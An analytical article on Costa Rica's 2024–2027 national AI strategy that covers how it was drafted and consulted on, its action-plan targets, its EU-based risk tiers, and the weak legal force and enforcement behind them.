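# Costa Rica's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA) 2024–2027

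## How the strategy was drafted, up to October 2024

The *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (ENIA) is Costa Rica's national policy document on artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT) wrote it and published it on 24 October 2024. The strategy's general objective is to promote the ethical, safe and responsible use, adoption and development of AI, for the benefit of citizens and without harm to them. The work is divided into seven themes, called axes (*ejes*), ranging from ethics and public services to training and research.

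MICITT, the lead ministry for science, technology and telecommunications, sets public policy in those fields and coordinates the bodies that carry it out, but it cannot make law by publishing a strategy. A strategy can guide the ministry's own work and help other parts of the executive plan theirs. Imposing new duties on companies, enforced by penalties, requires an act of the Legislative Assembly or a decree based on an existing law. Universities and municipalities also have tasks under the strategy, but they run their own affairs. *ACUERDO 024-011-2024* (2024), from the telecommunications regulator SUTEL, likewise treats the draft as a guide for decisions, not as a proposal for regulation. MICITT writes in the published text that the country still has to create and enact specific rules, decrees and guidelines on AI.

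The ENIA adopts the definition of "AI system" that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued in 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, works out from its inputs what outputs to produce. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can affect physical or virtual environments. Systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. MICITT also adopts the OECD's four phases of an AI system's life cycle: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring.

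Seven months earlier, MICITT had used a definition from Red GEALC, the Latin American and Caribbean e-government network. It described AI as technologies that let machines imitate human intelligence and added a list of uses, which gives officials little help in deciding whether a given program counts as AI. The OECD definition is somewhat more useful because it refers to what the program does with its inputs. MICITT's plain-language explanation obscures this improvement by crediting the OECD with the idea of tasks that normally require human intelligence, which is not in the OECD definition.

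### From the first study to the consultation draft

Plans for a national AI laboratory date from a 2020 declaration, but the groundwork for the strategy began in the second half of 2022. Over those months, MICITT and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) studied the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and public and private sector representatives reviewed the findings in two workshops. This account comes from the consultation draft of MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024), dated 12 March 2024. It is consistent with a contract for a diagnosis and a list of priorities for the national strategy, under the IDB's *Support for the guiding framework for the responsible and ethical use* of AI in Costa Rica.

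In their findings, the drafters identified several problems. Costa Rica spent 0.37% of its GDP on research and development, while an IDB study considered 2.5% the right level. Only 13 of 267 public institutions reached a high level of digital maturity in the Comptroller General's 2022 index. In April 2022 a ransomware attack struck some thirty public bodies, including MICITT, and a further attack disabled the public health service's systems. The drafters also considered the penalties for misuse of personal data under Law 8968, the data protection law, inadequate. For AI's potential benefits, they relied on a 2019 Microsoft estimate that it could raise average annual growth from 3.5% to between 5.6% and 7.8%. A later chapter of the draft misstates this as a 7.8% rise in GDP.

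In February 2023 MICITT held an event called *Hacia una Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica* ("Towards an AI strategy in Costa Rica"). Bustillos, Murillo and colleagues (2024) connect the event with the recommendation on the ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and name UNESCO and the National Centre for High Technology (CeNAT) as the ministry's partners. In March Centroamerica360 reported that MICITT had signed a letter of commitment with UNESCO. The two sides promised to hold workshops and search for AI projects, with support from the development bank CAF. The strategy was due in August 2023, and meeting that date would have made Costa Rica the first country in Central America with an AI policy.

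The strategy was published fourteen months after that date. The March draft describes each phase of the drafting, from a review of existing laws and foreign strategies to the planned launch, but gives no reason for the delay. According to its bibliography, the drafters consulted two sources, including the Microsoft estimate, on 13 August 2023, so they were still gathering material in the month the strategy was due. The text did not reach its validation workshops until the end of January 2024. No ministry document explains whether money, staff or the speed of events caused the delay.

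### Who took part

About a hundred people from government, business, civil society, universities and international organisations attended the validation workshops, which ran from the last week of January to the first week of February 2024. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture (IICA) supported the exercise. The draft's chapter on validation contains no list of participants, breakdown by sector, or account of how the organisers chose people or handled disagreement. The only method it describes is discussion in person, axis by axis.

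MICITT presents the results as opportunities and strengths of the strategy, though much of what follows is criticism. Participants wanted clear, realistic lines of action and an action plan with responsibilities and indicators. They thought the data protection agency, PRODHAB, needed more technical capacity to sustain the strategy. In the infrastructure discussion, they pointed out that the region cannot host its own AI models and that internet access remains unequal. The group on government talked about public employees who fear for their jobs and institutions that publish no open data. Others asked for a national technical committee and for oversight bodies to help evaluate the ENIA, so that the assessment would be objective.

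The chapter does not record which of these points changed the text. It also covers the axis on institutions twice and numbers infrastructure as Axis 7, although infrastructure is Axis 3 elsewhere in the document. Workshop participants may have worked from an earlier arrangement of the axes.

MICITT opened the public consultation on 22 March 2024. One submission is on record in full, from SUTEL, which regulates telecommunications and is the sector's competition authority. In its *INFORME SOBRE LA PROPUESTA DE ESTRATEGIA NACIONAL DE INTELIGENCIA ARTIFICIAL 2024* (2024), dated 11 April, SUTEL warned that firms could use algorithms to collude or to favour their own services, and that control over data could shut out new competitors. It also objected to being left off the list of relevant actors, since the draft counts telecommunications networks among the technologies AI depends on. SUTEL asked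 for four principles from the telecommunications law to be added to the strategy's own: non-discrimination, publicity, benefit to the user and effective competition. It recommended weighing the costs and benefits of any later rules and regulating lightly, as was done with the early internet.

SUTEL's three-member council lacked a quorum in April because the appointments to two of its seats had lapsed. To meet the deadline, the council's president, Arias Leitón, therefore sent the report to MICITT as preparatory work (*Informe sobre la propuesta de “Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024”*, 2024). The restored council approved it on 22 May. There is no record of a reply from the ministry or of how many submissions it received. The published ENIA has no chapter on the consultation.

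According to the strategy's opening page, MICITT validated the document with the public sector, civil society, the private sector and academia. The evidence for this is the workshops of early 2024, but those dealt with a text that the ministry later rearranged. No source shows that anyone outside the ministry validated the new version.

The credits are harder to interpret. They name one official as the writer, Marlon Ávalos Elizondo, MICITT's director of research, development and innovation, and then thank 25 bodies, six of which are units of MICITT. Among the rest are:

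- the IDB, and separately its fAIr LAC initiative for responsible AI in the region, along with CAF and Costa Rica's central bank;
- UNESCO, the OECD, IICA and the University for Peace;
- the information and communication chambers Infocom and CAMTIC, and the Chamber of Industries;
- the council of public university rectors (CONARE), PRODHAB, the standards institute INTECO and Paniamor, a foundation for children's rights.

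The acknowledgements show that organisations contributed, but not how. According to the March draft, the IDB contributed through consultancies, while the Konrad Adenauer Foundation and IICA helped with workshops. UNESCO's part is visible in the letter of commitment and the event of February 2023. The acknowledgements are the only evidence that the business chambers, CONARE and Paniamor contributed. They may well have attended the workshops, but outsiders cannot check this without a list of participants. The acknowledgements omit SUTEL, although it answered the consultation, and name no trade union or municipality.

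### What changed between March and October

The cover of the published document has the number 2.6 and the date 23 August 2024, while the credits page has "version 1.0" and 24 October. "Version 1.0" probably means the first public edition of a text that the ministry had finished in August. The draft also has seven axes, but they differ from the seven in the published text. The names used below for two of the published axes, infrastructure and international leadership, are short forms from the OECD's database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2025).

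| Draft, March 2024 | Published text, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Responsibility and ethics | 1. Ethical, safe and responsible AI |
| 2. Territorial coordination and development hubs | 2. Territorial coordination and economic development |
| 3. Digital infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| 4. Smart government | 4. Smart government |
| 5. Training and retention of knowledge | 5. Training and development of talent |
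| 6. Security and privacy of data and of AI use | No axis of its own |
| 7. Institutional climate, rules and collaborative governance | No axis of its own |
| One result under infrastructure | 3. Promotion of research, development and innovation |
| One result under smart government | International leadership |

The published ENIA dropped the draft's axis on data security and privacy, although both the 2022 study and the workshop participants had found data protection weak. This removed little planned work, because the axis had only one expected result, an instrument due in 2025 to reduce risks from poor data quality, which is a separate issue from privacy. The published text keeps data protection as a principle and as a condition for sharing data between institutions.

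Under the draft's axis on institutions, MICITT was to have a governance framework in line with international standards by the end of 2024, evaluation tools in 2025, and public officials able to supervise the use of AI by 2026. In the published version, Axis 1 covers both rules and ethics. Under that axis, MICITT's *RESUMEN FICHA TÉCNICA ENIA* (2024) stresses the need for a clear body of rules. The ministry also added a chapter on risk management, which had no equivalent in the draft.

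Research, by contrast, gained its own axis in the final strategy. In the draft, applied research was a single result under infrastructure, with the latest deadline of any, 2027. International work also gained its own axis, having been limited in the draft to a line on learning from other countries' policies through international bodies. The published text discusses at length Costa Rica's seats in the OECD's AI governance group, the Global Partnership on AI and the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's initiative on advanced AI), none of which the March draft mentions. Axis 2 kept most of its name, but its subject changed. The draft had tied it to the national strategies on decarbonisation and the bioeconomy, while the final description concerns regional laboratories, clusters and AI in small and medium-sized firms.

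MICITT also revised the reasoning. According to the draft, each strategic objective came from a national priority, but the objective of better public services had no corresponding priority, and the priority of using AI to cut the fiscal deficit led, strangely, to the objective of training the population. The final text drops the fiscal deficit and makes better public services a priority, matched to the objective of the same name. The draft also presented findings on workers in the United States as "our results", whereas the final text refers to analyses in general.

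No available source gives the ministry's reasons for the new arrangement. The consultation record does not explain it, since SUTEL asked to be included among the actors and requested extra principles but did not object to the list of axes. The workshops point, if anything, towards more attention to data protection.

The tables in the March draft listed 35 expected results, with six due in 2024 and 22 in 2025. The 2024 results included a guide to the ethical use of AI in the public sector and a regulatory sandbox, where developers can try new systems under supervision and adapted rules. The strategy's publication was delayed until late October, which left about two months for all six. MICITT later placed its targets in a separate action plan.

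The draft provided for an executive committee with members from MICITT, business, universities, civil society and education, and for regional working groups built on the ministry's community innovation laboratories. It also committed MICITT to an annual progress report and an evaluation every two years. The published strategy's table of contents lists no chapter on governance or monitoring.

These provisions may still exist elsewhere. MICITT describes the published document as a version simplified for easier reading and refers readers to its website for the complete one, but gives no title or direct link. The text also mentions an Annex 1 on how the ENIA fits with other national plans, but the table of contents lists no annex. A longer text therefore seems to exist, but no copy identified as the complete version has been found, so it is unclear whether the committee and the annual report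 are part of the strategy that MICITT adopted.

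## What the strategy promises and the targets set in 2025

The published strategy keeps the draft's annual report and its evaluation every two years, in a passage near the end that the table of contents omits. MICITT commits to covering results and obstacles in the report, and the strategy's impact and budget spending in the evaluation. The published strategy drops the draft's executive committee, and the ministry's Directorate of Research, Development and Innovation coordinates the work. The targets are in a separate action plan, agreed between MICITT and the institutions that have to meet them.

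### Objectives, principles and starting point

Below the general objective of ethical, safe and responsible AI there are four specific ones. The wording here follows the English edition, MICITT's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Costa Rica* (2024), which came out in February 2025:

- encourage ethical and regulatory frameworks for the use of AI and access to it;
- build skills, and spaces for sharing knowledge, among the population;
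- stimulate research, development and innovation in AI across different sectors;
- promote AI as a tool for better public services.

MICITT derives these objectives from five national priorities, but one objective fits its priority poorly. The labour market priority is largely about workers who will need new skills when automation changes their jobs, yet its objective is research and innovation.

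The seven guiding principles draw on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the OECD's AI principles. They are peace and human dignity; human oversight; transparency and explainability; equity and non-discrimination; responsibility; sustainability and well-being; and security, including cybersecurity and the protection of information. The five cross-cutting principles are a gender perspective; inclusion and accessibility; protection of data, intellectual property and privacy; support for research and innovation; and education and training.

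Each of the strategy's seven axes serves one specific objective. Ethical and safe AI (Axis 1) serves the objective on frameworks. Territorial development (Axis 2) and talent (Axis 5) serve the one on skills, while smart government (Axis 4) and digital infrastructure (Axis 6) serve the one on public services. Research (Axis 3) shares its objective with international leadership (Axis 7), which is mostly about diplomacy.

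MICITT relies on a University of Costa Rica survey to describe the public's experience of AI. In the survey, 56% of people had used AI at least once, while 40% of women, 29% of men and half of those over 55 knew nothing about it. According to the same passage, only 53% of people with a university degree had had any contact with AI. That does not fit with the higher figure for the whole population, though the percentages may refer to different groups of respondents. The survey dates from 11 September 2024, so MICITT was still adding to the strategy after 23 August, the date on its cover.

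A 2021 study by the export agency PROCOMER found that 35% of information and communication technology firms offered AI among their services, but only 1% specialised in it. Microsoft, which sells AI products, reported in 2024 that over 70% of small and medium-sized firms were investing in AI or planned to. MICITT had no figures for the public sector and was still collecting them. This gap matters because smart government is the axis with the most commitments.

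### How the action plan works

The latest known version of the action plan, MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024–2027* (2025), dates from August 2025. It has one long table for each axis. Each axis has several lines of action, each with expected results. For each result, the table lists one or more interventions, each with an objective, an indicator, a baseline, a target and a responsible body.

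For example, the commitment to check whether AI systems meet ethical standards falls under Axis 1, in line of action 1.1, which is to propose an ethical and regulatory framework. Expected result 1.1.3 is a measurement and validation system to ensure that those who develop and deploy AI comply with ethical and technical norms. Its two indicators, both with a baseline of zero, are the design of the mechanism, due in 2026, and the number of institutions assessed, with a target of ten in 2026 and ten more in 2027. MICITT's research and innovation directorate is responsible for both.

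MICITT therefore has to design the mechanism and apply it to ten institutions within the same year. The target is also weaker than the expected result, because MICITT would meet it even if all 20 institutions failed their assessments. It is unclear whether "institutions" includes private companies, although many AI developers are private.

### Ethics and rules

The gap between expected result and target is wider for the regulatory sandbox. The expected result is a working sandbox, but the only target is a management model for one, due in 2025. In the March 2024 draft, the sandbox itself was due in 2024.

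Another expected result under Axis 1 is a comprehensive ethical and regulatory framework that does not limit technological development. The plan does not provide for a national AI law or a general decree, and its only indicator that counts executive decrees concerns the radio spectrum. It provides for narrower texts: the Health Ministry's framework for AI in clinical diagnosis, due in 2025, and six policies on matters such as inclusion and sustainability, which MICITT is to put into effect in 2026 and 2027. Several institutions, including the state insurer INS and the electricity company ICE, plan internal policies on their use of AI.

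Data protection has a modest share of the plan, although workshop participants were concerned about it. The data protection agency, PRODHAB, is to issue a guide to good practice for AI projects in 2026 and train 300 public employees by 2027, but the plan includes no item for the agency's own staff or equipment. MICITT has to publish instructions on data governance in 2026, and ten institutions are to produce their own manuals by 2027.

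As a smaller commitment, the Planning Ministry intends to put icons on its publications to show the public how much AI contributed to them. It plans to complete the accompanying guide in 2027.

### Public services

Axis 4 takes up about a third of the August plan. Its main promise to the public is a digital catalogue of public-sector AI projects, which MICITT is to publish in 2026. If institutions report their projects fully, the catalogue will also provide the baseline the strategy lacks.

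Most of the other rows come from individual institutions and vary enormously in ambition:

- The Labour Ministry plans a chatbot for 2025.
- The National Emergency Commission expects AI to produce 600 preliminary hazard assessments of sites in 2026 and 1,500 in 2027.
- The water utility AyA wants AI in staff recruitment in 2025 and in the evaluation of purchase offers in 2026.
- The Ministry of Public Security aims to have eight AI systems in 2027, for units such as the drug police and the coastguard.
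- ICE, besides supplying electricity, has a project to forecast homicides.

The Costa Rican Social Security Fund (CCSS), which provides public health care, has some of the most consequential projects. One is a model to identify clinical and epidemiological patterns, predict illness and inform health policy. Its indicator is the percentage of design and implementation completed, with targets of 30% in 2025, 70% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. MICITT does not define what the fund must have finished to reach 30%. Because no target covers the model's accuracy or its effect on patients, the fund could reach 100% with a poor model.

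Much of the rest is training. The municipal development institute IFAM is to train 90 local governments in the ethical, safe and responsible use of AI, 30 a year from 2025. Axis 2 also has a target of 90 local governments trained in the use and management of AI systems, and Axis 4 has a target of 90 trained in how to buy AI tools. Another target is to train 60 local governments to use AI to support local business. One well-designed course might count towards several of these targets. By comparison, only nine local governments are to have an AI system in use by 2027.

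### Talent

The strategy gives a good deal of space to workers whose jobs may change or disappear. The plan's indicator for retraining them is the number of people in courses at the National Training Institute (INA), but the target is "to be defined". The target for the number of people taking introductory courses at the state's community computer centres is also undefined. This second omission is easier to defend, since MICITT first intends to map the population's training needs, in 2026.

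INA does have numerical targets for its own work. It plans to design 20 AI courses between 2024 and 2027 and to train 80% of its teaching staff. Under the heading "closing the gender gap", it aims to keep women at 40% of enrolment in AI courses. The baseline is also 40%, so INA can meet the target without narrowing the gap.

The Education Ministry has the most substantial plans, because they would change what pupils learn. It aims to raise the share of study programmes with content on AI, digital ethics and computational thinking from 10% to 50% by 2027. In technical education, it aims to raise the share of specialities that include AI from 1.5% to 43%.

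For teacher training, the ministry's targets are 3.67% of teachers in 2025 and 45% in both 2026 and 2027. It is unclear from the table whether these are separate yearly figures, which would mean almost 94% of teachers trained by the end of 2027, or running totals, which would mean 45%. INA's percentages in the same axis are clearly running totals.

At the other end of the scale, the Justice Ministry undertakes to train two members of staff a year.

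### Research and innovation

MICITT was to publish an agenda of research priorities in 2025. The Promotora, the state's innovation and research promotion agency, is to fund nine applied research projects linked to that agenda, three a year from 2025. The timing is awkward because the first three projects fall in the same year as the agenda that should guide them. The plan gives no budget for the nine projects and sets no target for national spending on research and development, even though the drafters had considered that spending too low.

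The remaining targets under this axis concern training more than research. The community innovation laboratories (LINC) are to teach 600 people AI skills by 2027, and 100 farm producers are to receive specialised technology each year.

### Regions, infrastructure and international leadership

Under Axis 2, MICITT wants the benefits of AI to reach beyond the Greater Metropolitan Area around the capital. The largest target is in cattle farming, where the rural development institute INDER is to provide 7,000 families with devices and AI tools for tracing their animals. INDER also has a project for 69 small rice producers. Twelve of the LINC are to receive new equipment, and 200 small businesses and farms are to take part in technical assistance programmes, up from 50.

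The infrastructure targets are firm for mobile networks and weak for computing. Three operators were to offer 5G services in 2025. The expected result for computing power is infrastructure installed in the country, but the only national target is a pre-feasibility study in 2027, the strategy's last year. The National Centre of Excellence in AI features prominently in the strategy's executive summary but has no indicator or target in the August plan.

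Under Axis 7, MICITT wants Costa Rica to be a leader in the global governance of AI. The axis has four indicators: actions to promote the country's position, international activities attended, work on AI provisions in trade agreements, and projects with outside funding. The targets for all four are "to be defined".

### What the targets measure

Most of the indicators count documents, courses, people trained or percentages of work completed. This is understandable in a three-year plan, since a country without guidelines or trained staff needs to develop those first. But under Axis 1, for example, no indicator measures whether AI systems have become safer or fairer.

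Some targets count services that reach people, such as the cattle-tracing tools or the 1,200 people whom the women's institute INAMU wants to serve through AI. These targets measure use, not whether anyone is better off. The only indicator of a model's accuracy is the Social Protection Board's, for AI in managing the lottery. It combines the share of correct predictions with error rates, but its baseline of 6 and targets of 4, 6 and 8 have no unit, which makes them hard to interpret.

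Other figures are unreliable. The LINC have a target of 6,000 AI training sessions but a baseline of 323,200, more than fifty times as many. The Finance Ministry is to attend 90 activities a year on the ethical framework and another 90 on data guidelines, though both figures may be percentages with the percent sign missing. INS has a target of one approved AI policy in each of three years, but the notes beside the figures describe a single policy and two revisions.

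Repeated rows also make the plan look larger than it is, and anyone who adds up the rows to measure progress will count some commitments twice. Four of the social security fund's commitments, including the predictive health model, appear twice under Axis 4. Axis 2 and Axis 3 both list a study of AI needs at the power company CNFL and the target of a hundred farm producers a year.

The action plan has no budget column. The OECD's July 2025 database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*, lists budget information as "Not available". Institutions may pay for their commitments out of their ordinary budgets, but the plan does not show which commitments have funds. When MICITT evaluates budget spending, it will have no planned amounts in the action plan for comparison.

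### Revisions between March and August 2025

The March version of MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024–2027* (2025) has 31 numbered pages, and the August version has 51. Most of the added length comes from institutions that joined between March and August. No target that appears in both versions moved to a later year. The delays occurred earlier, between the 2024 draft and the March plan.

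| Commitment | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in technical schools | 370 graduates in the AI speciality by 2027 | 43% of technical specialities with AI content in 2027 |
| AI in the school technology subject | Schools and students reached, both to be defined | 50% of study programmes with AI content in 2027, plus measures for school networks |
| Online courses for students | Number of students trained, to be defined | Agreements and joint projects with outside partners |
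| Training of public school teachers | To be defined | 3.67% in 2025, then 45% in each of two years |
| Social security fund | No commitments | Seven commitments, four of them entered twice |
| National Centre of Excellence | Number of actions, target to be defined | No indicator, target to be defined |

The revision reduced the number of undefined targets from thirteen to nine. All four that were removed were in education, where the Education Ministry had not yet formally joined in March and later added its own indicators. The revision also dropped the target of 370 graduates, 70 in 2025 and 150 in each of the following two years, which was among the clearest in the March plan. The newer targets for technical schools cover many more pupils but do not measure how many finish a course in AI.

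The revision also introduced some of the errors. The March plan had a target of training 90% of staff at an institution that MICITT had not yet named. The August version still has that row, with the institution unnamed, and a nearly identical row for INAMU lists 90% as the baseline and 33% as the target for each year. The 1,200 people INAMU wants to serve also appear as a target in one row and as the baseline in another.

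An asterisk in the August 2025 version marks seven institutions that were still formalising their participation: ICE, AyA, PROCOMER, the tourism institute, the housing and urban planning institute INVU, the Social Protection Board and the Planning Ministry. According to the OECD's entry, signed commitments from each institution are one of the tools for monitoring the strategy, and the Planning Ministry, one of the seven, shares that monitoring with MICITT.

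## What the strategy says about risk, and the state of regulation

The chapter on risk management is the part of the strategy that most resembles a set of rules. In it, MICITT sorts AI systems into four tiers by the harm they could do and sets out measures for each. MICITT based this approach on the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than three months before the strategy was published.

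### The four tiers

| Tier | Which systems | Examples in the text | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Significant threat to human rights, public safety or the country's fundamental values | Technology for weapons that are not permitted, mass facial recognition for surveillance, social scoring | Ban on development or use in Costa Rica |
| High | Significant effect on people's lives | Systems in health, education and justice | Detailed impact assessment before deployment, mandatory human oversight, third-party audits, clear accountability |
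| Medium | No direct effect on fundamental rights, but a possible effect on fairness and social justice | Recommendation systems on digital platforms, AI tools for public administration | Transparency, periodic review by ethics and technical committees, ways to correct faults |
| Low | No significant effect on people's lives | Spam filters, AI in video games | Basic standards of safety and functionality, monitoring for faults |

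An assessment has to cover five factors:

- the effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and autonomy;
- possible bias in the training data and the algorithms;
- vulnerability to cyberattacks;
- whether users can understand the system, and whether someone can explain and justify its decisions;
- energy use and carbon footprint.

MICITT gives no weights or thresholds for these factors and does not say who carries out the assessment. Two institutions could therefore put the same system in different tiers. A program that uses a lot of electricity but is otherwise harmless does not clearly fit any tier.

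The strategy calls for regular internal and external audits after deployment to look for new risks, check that the measures work and review how the system reaches its decisions. It does not specify how often the audits should take place or what qualifications the auditors need, and it does not require the results to be published. MICITT also commits to keep revising the framework with feedback from users and experts.

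The line between high and medium risk is the hardest to draw, because the strategy gives "AI tools for public administration" as an example of medium risk, and many such tools affect people's lives considerably. In MICITT's action plan, the social security fund CCSS intends to use AI in granting financial benefits, by analysing profiles and predicting needs, and the water utility AyA wants to use it in staff recruitment. The EU Act treats both recruitment and decisions on essential public benefits as high-risk uses. In Costa Rica, either institution could cite the public administration example and choose the lighter duties, even though MICITT's list of risks includes discrimination in hiring.

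### What MICITT took from the EU, and what it changed

A highlighted line in the chapter states that the strategy adopts the EU's classification of risk as unacceptable, high, medium and low. The EU calls the last two tiers "limited" and "minimal", as MICITT correctly reports five pages earlier. The duties also differ. For limited risk, the EU mainly requires transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, while MICITT wants committees to review medium-risk systems periodically. For most high-risk uses, the EU lets providers check their own systems, whereas MICITT calls for third-party audits. Costa Rica also added an environmental factor to the criteria for classifying systems.

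On paper, the Costa Rican framework is stricter in places. But the EU Act has a detailed list of high-risk uses, authorities to supervise them, and fines, while MICITT's chapter has none of these. MICITT also did not adopt the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many purposes. Under the strategy, such a model has no clear risk tier until someone uses it for a particular purpose.

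MICITT's ban on facial recognition covers only "mass" recognition for surveillance, and the strategy doesn't define "mass". The ban has no exceptions, whereas the EU's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions for certain serious cases. Earlier in the strategy, in a survey of useful applications, MICITT presents facial recognition as a way to improve urban security and respond quickly to crime. The strategy could therefore be read as both supporting and banning a police camera network that uses facial recognition.

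MICITT also names the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima AI Process as influences. The NIST framework and the OECD principles do not sort AI systems into risk tiers. The Hiroshima Process calls for thorough evaluation before deployment, similar to the impact assessment for high-risk systems.

### The fifteen risks

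Before setting out the tiers, the ENIA lists fifteen risks. Five concern people's rights and choices: bias, loss of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, decisions without human involvement, and influence on political and social decisions. Four are economic or social: job losses, the decline of human skills, unequal access, and less room for creativity. Three concern security and information: cyberattacks, military use and surveillance, and fake content. The other three are misreading of social context, the cost of maintaining systems, and energy use.

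The strategy's heading refers to risks "in Costa Rica", but the entries under it rely on international research and include no Costa Rican cases or figures. Even the entry on cyberattacks does not mention the 2022 ransomware attack.

The strategy's list of risks does not include loss of control over advanced AI or dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models. The entry on autonomous decisions covers ethical dilemmas in fields such as medicine, not systems that evade correction. The entry on cyberattacks covers attacks on AI systems, but not attacks carried out by AI. There is nothing on AI that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The provision that comes closest to addressing these risks is the strategy's security principle, which calls for ways to supervise, interrupt and safely switch off systems that behave in unwanted or harmful ways.

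The omission matters even though Costa Rica does not train such models, because its institutions use models from abroad and attackers can too. A country that imports its AI has at least as much reason as one that trains its own to address the models' capabilities in its risk framework.

### Human control, opting out and military use

The strategy's firmest language is in its principles. Under the principle of human oversight, people keep final control of AI systems, and ethical and legal responsibility must always rest with an identifiable person or organisation. Critical decisions, such as those of life or death, can never be delegated completely to AI. For example, a medical professional must review and approve any AI-assisted diagnosis before the patient hears of it, and judges must be able to review algorithms that assist them.

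Because of the word "completely", a doctor who approves hundreds of diagnoses a day without looking closely would satisfy the wording while exercising little control. MICITT asks for "effective" oversight but sets no test for it, such as requiring enough time to examine each case or evidence that reviewers sometimes overrule the system.

Under the strategy's transparency principle, people will have the right to know whenever they are dealing with AI and to decide that it should not affect them. Companies should tell customers when they use AI and offer a way to avoid it. Citizens should receive a clear explanation of automated government decisions, including the data and algorithms used.

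The right to know is workable for chatbots and individual decisions, but the right not to be affected is much harder to apply, and MICITT attaches no exceptions to it. A bank cannot let a fraudster opt out of fraud detection, and a resident cannot opt out of a district-wide flood forecast. Read literally, the clause would rule out many of the uses the action plan promotes. A narrower right to have a person decide one's own case would be easier to honour.

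The strategy addresses military use under its principle of peace and human dignity. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and MICITT cites the country's pacifist identity in undertaking to discourage the development and use of AI for military purposes. The principle applies to every military purpose, including logistics and intelligence, but does not prohibit any of them. The top risk tier does contain a ban, but a much narrower one, on technology for *armamento no permitido* (weapons that are not permitted). MICITT does not say which weapons those are or which law decides. A company in Costa Rica that wrote targeting software for a lawful foreign weapon would go against the principle but might not fall under the ban. Even so, the strategy addresses military AI, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

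### Who is to manage risks and incidents

MICITT divides the practical work between two bodies. The National Digital Government Agency (ANGD) is to lead AI projects across the public sector, advise institutions, administer project funds and help systems exchange data safely. It could also check automated decisions for bias. MICITT's cybersecurity directorate is to prevent and respond to attacks and other incidents.

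In the final wording of the bill that created ANGD, Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly placed the agency under MICITT but gave it operational independence. ANGD may employ the professionals and technicians it needs, but this does not show that it has hired them. The strategy describes ANGD's tasks as leadership, support and coordination, which do not include stopping another institution's system or imposing a penalty. It also lists the coordination of risk assessments and contingency plans among ANGD's tasks but assigns this work to "the Directorate", so it is unclear which body should do it.

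Under the strategy, the cybersecurity directorate is to receive AI-based forensic tools that can detect suspicious financial patterns, attacks on networks and manipulated content. Its operations centre is to monitor the AI systems that public institutions use. The national incident response team (CSIRT) should prepare in particular for failures in autonomous decisions and deliberate manipulation of algorithms. It would coordinate containment, advise on restoring the system, look for the root cause and support the judicial authorities when a case has legal consequences.

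This sequence is sensible, but the first step is missing because MICITT does not define an AI incident precisely or require anyone to report one. A hospital whose diagnostic model began to miss cases might treat the problem as an ordinary software fault and not report it to the CSIRT.

Line 4.2 of the August 2025 plan is titled as a comprehensive framework for managing AI risk and responding to incidents, but all its targets are for training. MICITT's digital governance and cybersecurity directorates are each to run six training activities, and the Planning and Finance ministries are to train their own staff. The plan has no target for the forensic tools, the monitoring of public AI systems or the CSIRT's preparations, and it does not make ANGD responsible for any commitment. Neither the strategy nor the plan gives staff numbers or funds for these duties.

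### A test case: forecasting homicides

A homicide-forecasting project in the action plan shows how the framework would work in practice. ICE, the state electricity company, is to combine information from the judicial investigation agency OIJ with other sources, profile each canton and produce short-term homicide forecasts. The stated purpose is to strengthen control, monitoring and prevention. ICE is to cover 30% of cantons in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

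High risk is a better fit for the forecasts than medium risk, which is only for systems without a direct effect on fundamental rights. If the police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol and whom to stop, they will affect residents of some cantons. Justice is also one of MICITT's examples of high risk. The argument for medium risk is that the forecasts are a tool for public administration and concern places rather than named people. The EU Act makes a similar distinction, since its ban on predicting crime applies to assessments of individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits.

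ICE would then need a detailed impact assessment before the first forecast. Bias would be a central question. Police generally record homicides more fully than lesser crimes, but the plan does not identify the "other sources". If these include arrests or reports from patrols, heavier policing would generate more records, which would seem to justify still heavier policing. Many cantons have few homicides in any short period, so one or two deaths could change a forecast sharply. An outside auditor would need to compare the forecasts with what happened, and a named official would have to answer for how the police used them. The right to opt out could not apply, because nobody can withdraw from a forecast for a canton.

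The plan includes none of these safeguards. Its only indicator is the percentage of cantons analysed, so ICE could meet the target even if its forecasts were inaccurate. The row lists no police body as a partner, so it is unclear who would act on the results.

Enforcement is even weaker. MICITT's planned compliance checks are to start in the same year as the forecasts and may not cover ICE. ANGD could advise. The data protection agency PRODHAB has a role if the project processes personal data, but totals for a whole canton may not count as personal data. A resident could still go to court over a violation of constitutional rights, but the case would rest on the Constitution, not on the risk tier.

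### Legal force and the national code

MICITT describes the systems in the top tier as prohibited, but the strategy cannot itself prohibit anything. A company that built a social scoring system would face no penalty under the strategy, though it might break the data protection law or another existing law.

The framework is to take effect through the action plan and the National Code of Digital Technologies (CNTD). The action plan includes no commitment to classify systems by tier. The CNTD is MICITT's set of technical rules for digital services, which Executive Decree 44507-MICITT made official. According to the version history in MICITT's *Código Nacional de Tecnologías Digitales* (2026), the code dates from February 2020, and a second version in July 2021 added a national framework for exchanging data between systems. The code is older than the strategy and covers a much wider subject.

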